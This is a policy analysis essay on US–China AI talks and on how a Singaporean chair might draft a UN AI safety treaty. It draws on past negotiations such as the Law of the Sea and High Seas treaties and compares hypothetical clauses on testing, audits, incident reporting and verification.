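| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments |
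| September 2026 | Washington | The two sides set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |

Little cooperation followed the agreement on nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. China had treated the Geneva talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans had treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

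Chinese and US officials held the first session of their new AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because AI shares an agenda with tariffs, a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the dialogue. A negotiation under a third country or the UN would be less exposed to that risk.

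The two governments don't even agree on what to call AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese State Council published nearly the same sentences with "AI" wherever the American version had "SI". The governments can use different words in separate summaries, but a treaty needs a definition that both will sign, and finding one is traditionally the job of a neutral chair.

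The incident channel is also poorly defined so far. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. By 17 November public statements still hadn't specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he presented the agreement on military decisions as one of the trip's major achievements, and AsiaOne's account of his remarks doesn't mention testing.

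Russia joined the United States and China for a summit in the same city, where the three issued a declaration on subjects including nuclear risk, energy and UN reform. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) does not list AI among those subjects, though Vladimir Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance. Two days later, Wong said the world was too complex for three powers to run, Yew reported.

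Specialists disagree about how far the bilateral talks should go. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this unrealistic for the next phase. It recommends frequent meetings between technical experts and warns against turning them into a negotiation in which each side gives something up. More ambitious talks would also face a practical problem, because neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

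If the talks stay as modest as Brookings recommends, they will produce no treaty text, and another country could still draft one. The talks might even make drafting easier, since American and Chinese experts who had compared their tests would begin with fewer misunderstandings. If Triolo's more ambitious version succeeds, the two powers could settle the hardest terms in private and present them to everyone else.

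In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons complained that they were giving up a great deal for little in return, so the next joint draft, in January 1968, added a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The August drafts had left the article on safeguards blank because the two powers and their allies couldn't yet agree on inspections. In a similar AI negotiation, Singapore would be proposing amendments to somebody else's draft, and it might get most of its influence from the parts that Washington and Beijing had failed to finish.

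Even a successful bilateral deal would not guarantee Singapore the incident warnings it needs. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. If an American agent broke into a hospital network in Singapore, the warning would go to Beijing, and Singapore would learn of the break-in only if one of the two governments, or the developer, chose to tell it.

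## How far a drafter's preferences shape a treaty text

If Washington and Beijing left the drafting to others and a Singaporean got the job, she would bring her own views about AI to it. Research on negotiations suggests that a drafter can change a treaty quite a lot, but only within limits set by the governments reading the text.

### What a drafter can do

Governments routinely give some of their power to whoever chairs a negotiation. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006) argues that they do this because talks among many governments often fail without a strong chair. The agenda fills with more proposals than anyone can discuss. Governments also hide the worst terms they would accept, because a government that reveals them will probably get them, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal.

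A chair can help with both problems. In return she gets control over procedure and private knowledge of what each side wants.

A chair's most obvious tool is the first draft. When proposals pile up, she can replace them with her own single text, as the committee chairs at the law of the sea conference did in 1975. Anyone who dislikes a clause then has to persuade the others to change it. If one government wants developers to report AI incidents within 24 hours, another wants 30 days and a third wants no duty to report, and the chair writes 15 days, most of the argument will be about that deadline, which already puts the third government at some disadvantage.

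The chair also decides which disagreements the draft shows. Negotiators put square brackets around words they haven't agreed on, so a clause might read "developers [shall] [should] report". An option in brackets is still under negotiation, but if the chair drops an option, its supporters must ask for it back. Early drafts of the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, kept an option for the treaty's members to decide together whether a potentially harmful activity could go ahead. The final text leaves that decision to the government responsible for the activity.

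Timing matters because governments usually reject a compromise while they still hope to win outright. In August 2022, Rena Lee, the Singaporean who presided over the high seas talks, suspended what was meant to be the last session when delegates couldn't agree. They reached a deal the following March, after talking through the night and past their deadline.

The last tool is the package deal. In 2017, negotiators working on what became the Singapore Convention on Mediation settled five disputed issues together, including whether to write a treaty at all. Some governments wanted a binding convention, and others wanted a model law that countries could copy or ignore. The package included both. A Singaporean drafter could propose the same for AI, with a short treaty for governments that want duties and a model law for those that don't.

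The chair's private knowledge makes all of these tools more powerful. For example, three groups of countries might be negotiating the deadline for incident reports. One will accept 5 days or more, another will accept 7 days or more, and the third wants quick warnings and won't accept more than 15. Anything from 7 to 15 days would satisfy everyone, but only the chair knows this, because each group told her its limit in confidence. Finding this range helps all three groups, but it also lets her propose 7 days if she likes strict rules or 15 if she likes light ones, and either will look like a fair compromise. Her preferences could therefore more than double the deadline, but she couldn't get 30 days because the third group would refuse.

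Tallberg argues that a chair has two separate effects: she first makes an agreement possible and then steers it towards the version she likes best. His main evidence comes from the European Union, where governments took turns to chair. Tallberg (2009) concludes that they used the chair to shape how the gains from agreements were shared, and then asks how far this applies elsewhere. It probably applies less at the UN. Governments that take turns can tolerate a biased chair because their own turn is coming, but Singapore might chair an AI convention only once.

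### What holds the drafter back

Governments can limit a chair's influence before she writes anything by choosing who she is and what the talks cover. Tallberg expects governments that elect a chair to reduce the risk of bias by picking someone from a country whose preferences are weak or near the middle. They can also impose time limits or appoint a co-chair to monitor her. If governments chose a Singaporean because Singapore seemed moderate, they would be choosing her partly because she seemed unlikely to move the text very far.

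A treaty text from a Singaporean chair might be mild because most governments already wanted one like that when they elected her. Singapore's light touch would then appear to have shaped the treaty without having done so.

Chairs may also choose not to push their own preferences. Tallberg sets out a rival theory in which chairs try to be neutral because they think they should be, and lose the delegates' trust if they aren't. A drafter who cared about her reputation might propose 11 days in the example above, whatever she privately preferred.

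Decision rules can matter more than the chair's preferences. If a fourth group of countries refuses any deadline shorter than 14 days, and the talks require consensus, the range she can choose from shrinks from 7–15 days to 14–15, so her preference can move the deadline by only one day. Under majority voting, she could restore the full range by leaving the fourth group out, but this would not be worthwhile if that group were the United States.

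Delegations can still reopen a text that is nearly finished. In 1981 the new Reagan administration decided to review the draft Law of the Sea Convention, which American diplomats had spent years negotiating. Other governments offered some changes, but the United States asked for a vote in April 1982 and voted against the treaty, which passed by 130 votes to 4.

Ratification comes last, and the drafter does not control it. In the United States it normally requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can keep the country out of a treaty that its diplomats helped write.

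### Three treaties with a Singaporean in the chair

Singaporeans chaired all or part of the talks that produced three modern UN treaties. If drafters passed on their country's preference for light rules, these treaties might impose weaker duties.

| | Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | High Seas Treaty (2023) | Singapore Convention on Mediation (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean in the chair | Tommy Koh, from 1981 | Rena Lee | Natalie Morris-Sharma |
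| A central duty | Settle most disputes through a court or arbitration if talks fail | Assess serious environmental risks before authorising an activity | Enforce settlements that companies reach through mediation |
| Reservations | None, though states can exclude some kinds of dispute | None in general | Two specific ones |
| Outside body | Courts, tribunals and a seabed authority | The members' conference, plus the 1982 convention's courts | None, since national courts enforce it |
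| United States | Never joined | Signed but has not ratified | Signed in 2019 |

All three are binding, and two give outside bodies considerable power. A government that joins the Law of the Sea Convention can be taken to a tribunal without agreeing to that particular case. The Philippines brought such a case against China and largely won it in 2016, even though China had excluded disputes over boundaries and military activities. China refused to accept the award, so giving a tribunal this power doesn't guarantee that governments will comply with its rulings.

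This counts against the idea that Singaporeans naturally produce soft treaties, but it is little evidence of what they add. Koh's predecessor, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, drafted the first text on dispute settlement in 1975, several years before Koh took over. The High Seas Treaty later borrowed the 1982 convention's dispute settlement procedures. Both treaties got their strongest feature from an earlier text, so the first drafter's choices remained through several changes of chair.

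Koh did more to shape another part of the 1982 convention, the payments companies would owe for mining the deep seabed. In the late 1970s he chaired a group on these payments. Delegates disagreed about how profitable the mines would be until researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provided a computer model that both rich and poor countries could question. The model helped them agree on payments that rose with a mine's profits. A Singaporean drafter could use shared AI tests in much the same way, to get delegates to debate measurements instead of motives.

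But the United States and other industrial countries objected to the seabed rules and eventually got their way. In 1994 governments adopted a new agreement that set aside most of the payment terms from Koh's group. Koh's skill had helped negotiators reach an agreement, but it wasn't enough to get the most important country to accept it. The full US Senate never voted on the convention, even after the 1994 changes.

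The High Seas Treaty is a closer model for AI testing. Before a government authorises an activity such as a large ocean fertilisation experiment, it must check whether the activity could do serious harm and, if so, carry out a full assessment and publish it. Other members can raise concerns, and a scientific body can make recommendations, but the government decides. An AI treaty could have each government assess its own developers' models in this way. Singapore has shown some interest in the general idea. Officials at a meeting it hosted discussed practical steps including impact assessments and incident reporting, according to the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

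The mediation convention shows how a binding treaty can let companies choose whether it applies to them. If two companies settle a dispute over faulty chips through a mediator and one doesn't pay, the other can ask a court in any member country to enforce the settlement. However, a government may reserve the right to apply the convention only where the companies have agreed to it. If an AI treaty allowed the same reservation, a government that used it would have to enforce safety tests only on developers that had volunteered for them. The treaty would then be legally binding but about as demanding as AI Verify.

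### The chair and her country

A Singaporean chair doesn't speak for Singapore. When a Singaporean chaired the high seas talks, Singapore had a separate delegation, which could disagree with her drafts as any other delegation could. Blavoukos and Bourantonis point out that a chair can be an outsider with no direct stake or can come from one of the parties. A Singaporean chairing AI talks would come from one of the parties, and Singapore's delegates would have instructions from their government.

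Governments readily treat a diplomat's success as the country's own. In its account of Balakrishnan's 2025 speech to the UN, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) listed the country's contributions to international norms among examples of successful cooperation. But Rena Lee's work on the oceans is evidence of her own ability, not of what Singapore's cabinet would accept on AI.

Singapore's national position is easier to find in what its ministers say and which disputes it takes to court. The Star's *UN cannot allow violations of international law to become normalised* (2024) reports that Balakrishnan repeated Singapore's support for the International Court of Justice and the Law of the Sea Convention, and called for new instruments to strengthen international law. Singapore and Malaysia also took their dispute over the island of Pedra Branca to the court, which in 2008 awarded the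 island to Singapore and a nearby group of rocks to Malaysia.

A year later, Balakrishnan called the UN "the only game in town" because all 193 member states can take part (Baharudin, 2025, *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*). Singapore's interest in courts and universal institutions is older than its AI policy and works against its preference for light AI regulation.

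In *Statement by Mr Nathaniel Khng*, the Singaporean diplomat told the UN's legal committee that the treaty framework had long been the "cornerstone of cooperation" (Khng, 2025). He spoke mostly about electronic signatures, online databases and the use of AI to help draft treaties. He didn't discuss how strict treaties should be, so his praise for them isn't evidence that Singapore would draft a strict one.

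### Six clauses side by side

The table below presents the positions of Singapore and frontier-risk advocates as treaty clauses, none of which anyone has proposed. The clauses in the middle column are based on Singapore's statements, and those in the right-hand column are based on advocates' demands.

| Clause | Built from Singapore's statements | Built from advocates' demands |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each Party shall ensure that developers rigorously test and evaluate frontier models before deployment. | No Party shall allow the release of a frontier model until its regulator has tested and licensed it. An international agency may repeat the tests. |
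| Independent audit | An independent body [may] [shall] audit frontier AI systems, and shall tighten its requirements over time. | Independent auditors shall decide what to test, have access to systems that developers use in-house, and publish their findings. |
| Incident reporting | Interested Parties may share reports of serious incidents and near misses, in agreed categories and through a secure channel. | Developers shall investigate every serious incident and report it quickly and publicly. |
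| Capability thresholds | The Parties shall seek to agree on thresholds above which additional safeguards apply, and shall meet when a model crosses one. | Each Party shall halt development of any model that independent experts find to have crossed a common threshold. |
| Verification | The institution shall set common technical standards and help Parties to verify that developers meet them. | Each Party shall register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request. |
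| Penalties | Each Party shall deal with breaches under its own law. | Each Party shall impose severe penalties on developers. Parties may impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules. |

Singapore's testing clause combines Balakrishnan's call for rigorous testing, reported by Garekar, with the word "mandatory" from the statement Wong signed. The audit clause is based on Wong's global watchdog. It has brackets because it is unclear from Zaidi's summary whether audits would be compulsory. The reporting clause is based on Wong's pilot, which AsiaOne described as a scheme for interested parties.

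The thresholds come from Tan Kiat How's remarks, as reported by Lee. The meeting of states and the idea of helping with verification come from the Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Singapore's leaders don't seem to have said anything about penalties in an AI treaty, so the penalty clause is a guess based on how the country handles breaches at home.

The two powers have shown signs of accepting much less. These are the strongest versions that their conduct supports:

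| Clause | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each government arranges tests of its own developers' models | Each government does so and sets a pass mark |
| Independent audit | None by an outside body | None by an outside body |
| Incident reporting | A channel for warning China about serious incidents | A channel for warning the United States about serious incidents |
| Capability thresholds | None, only human involvement in military decisions that use AI | The same |
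| Verification | None for AI | None for AI |
| Penalties | Each government punishes its own developers | The same |

The testing row may overstate what governments would promise abroad, because it relies on what they do at home. The United States might not join any UN treaty.

The United States and China have both accepted foreign inspectors in other fields. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants. To protect some secrets, American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The entries for audit and verification therefore describe the two governments' present attitude to AI, which could change.

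The next table gives each version a score from 0 to 3 for obligation, precision and delegation, in that order. For obligation, 0 means the clause creates no legal duty and 3 means it creates an unconditional one. For precision, 0 means it defines no conduct and 3 means it sets an exact rule. For delegation, 0 means it gives no power to an outside body and 3 means it creates a body whose decisions are binding. All the scores are the author's judgement.

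| Clause | Singapore | Advocates | United States | China | First limit on a stronger clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | Testing science |
| Independent audit | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The powers' consent |
| Incident reporting | 0, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Singapore's preference |
| Capability thresholds | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Testing science |
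| Verification | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The powers' consent |
| Penalties | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | The powers' consent |

The last column lists the first obstacle a Singaporean drafter would meet if she tried to move her own clause towards the advocates' version. She would have to want the stronger duty, then define it, and only then could she ask the two powers to sign it.

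### Where each clause gets stuck

Singapore and both powers could probably accept a duty to test AI systems if each government carried out the tests itself. Agreeing on what counts as passing would be harder. China's pass mark is a poor model because much of its test concerns political content. The summary of the meeting in Singapore still lists the evaluation of AI risks as a research area, so a drafter who requires tests can't yet sensibly require a minimum score.

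Capability thresholds have the same problem, but worse. Even the advocates' clause gets only 1 for precision, because it relies on experts to recognise a threshold that nobody has yet defined. Washington and Beijing might well refuse a threshold, but the drafter would get stuck trying to define one before she could ask them. A limit on training computation would avoid this problem, but Balakrishnan told the Asia Society that he was "not even a believer" in just putting the brakes on AI, according to IANS.

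Gaps in the science are less of an excuse for a weak clause on audits, because an auditor can check whether a laboratory ran the tests it described, read the records of an incident and repeat an experiment without a perfect measure of danger. Singapore's prime minister has said the country wants a body that can do this. If he meant compulsory audits with binding results, Singapore's clause would rise from 1, 1, 2 to about 3, 1, 3 and give more power to an outside body than the advocates' clause does. Washington and Beijing would still be the first limit, because neither has shown any sign of letting foreigners audit its AI companies.

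Verification is similar. Inspectors could already count chips at a declared data centre, though they might miss a hidden one. Singapore has good reason to want such inspections, because Teo worries about countries relying on AI systems they can't fully inspect. So far her government has asked only for weaker measures, but that doesn't mean it opposes inspections, and a Singaporean chair could include the option in brackets to see who objected.

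Singapore fines companies heavily under its other digital laws, so penalties for AI developers would probably not be a problem for it, despite its light-touch approach to AI. A treaty could require each government to punish its own developers without demanding much of any government. Sanctions against states would be much harder to agree on, because the two governments with the most to fear from them are also the two whose consent matters most.

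On incident reporting, unlike the other subjects, Singapore's own preference is the first thing that would keep the text weak. Incident reporting needs no reliable test of danger, the two powers have agreed to set up a channel of their own, and California and the EU have already written reporting duties for developers. Yet Wong proposed a voluntary scheme, which is rather surprising, since Singapore has done its most diplomatic work on this subject.

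It is also the least certain result in the table. Wong was describing a pilot, and pilots are usually voluntary. If he wanted the wider framework to be compulsory, the first limit would become the powers' willingness to share reports with everyone, not just with each other. The result for testing could change in the opposite direction. If a Singaporean drafter wrote "encourage" instead of "ensure" in the clause above, its obligation score would fall to 1, and Singapore's preference would become the first limit on testing too.

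### A weak start, or a strong text without the powers

A drafter who accepted all these limits would produce a fairly weak treaty. Advocates fear, with some reason, that it would stay weak. A government under pressure to regulate can point to an existing agreement and say that the problem is already being dealt with. Officials build institutions around the first set of duties, and later changes need new ratifications. Tallberg's rival theory, in which institutions adapt slowly even when circumstances change, would also predict this.

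The risk is greater because AI diplomacy already produces many soft texts. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November 2026, describes the safe development of AI as a common responsibility and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA objected that the call lacked force. The companies' promise is worth having, but a convention that only repeated it would add very little safety, even if states ratified it.

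The reply is that a strong text without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to control. The Law of the Sea Convention partly supports each side. Its navigation rules work well without American membership, because the United States accepts most of them as customary law and its navy benefits from them. Its rules on seabed mining, where the United States wanted something different, work much less well and constrain it less. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the convention's system.

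AI testing looks more like mining than navigation, because a developer whose government stays out of the treaty can keep a commercial lead by skipping a test. Following the rule voluntarily therefore brings little benefit. The reply is stronger than the objection here, and a very strict text that neither power would join seems a poor use of a Singaporean chair's influence.

A drafter could try to prevent this by having the treaty take effect only once both powers have ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a similar rule, meant to protect countries from acting alone. It requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block the treaty for all the others. The United States and China are among the 44 and have signed but not ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

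The fear of a lasting ceiling mostly concerns amendment rules, which a drafter can influence. Delegates arguing over a deadline often pay less attention to how future members will change it. Singapore's interests are also clearer on amendment rules than on most of the duties. Balakrishnan told the UN that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, and in October he said that a few powerful states and technology companies must not monopolise the rules (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*).

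But one country, one vote could be unacceptable to the two powers. The 1994 seabed agreement offers a compromise. It lets separate groups of members each block a decision, and it guarantees the United States a place if it joins. In another compromise, members of the High Seas Treaty who can't reach consensus on a protected area can create one by a three-quarters vote, and a country that objects on certain grounds within 120 days can stay out of that decision without leaving the treaty.

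Applied to AI, this would let a modest treaty become stricter over time. The first text might give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California already does. If the members later voted to shorten the deadline to three days and the United States objected, it could keep the longer deadline in its own law. But the other members could still require any company that sold its models in their countries, including American companies, to report within three days.
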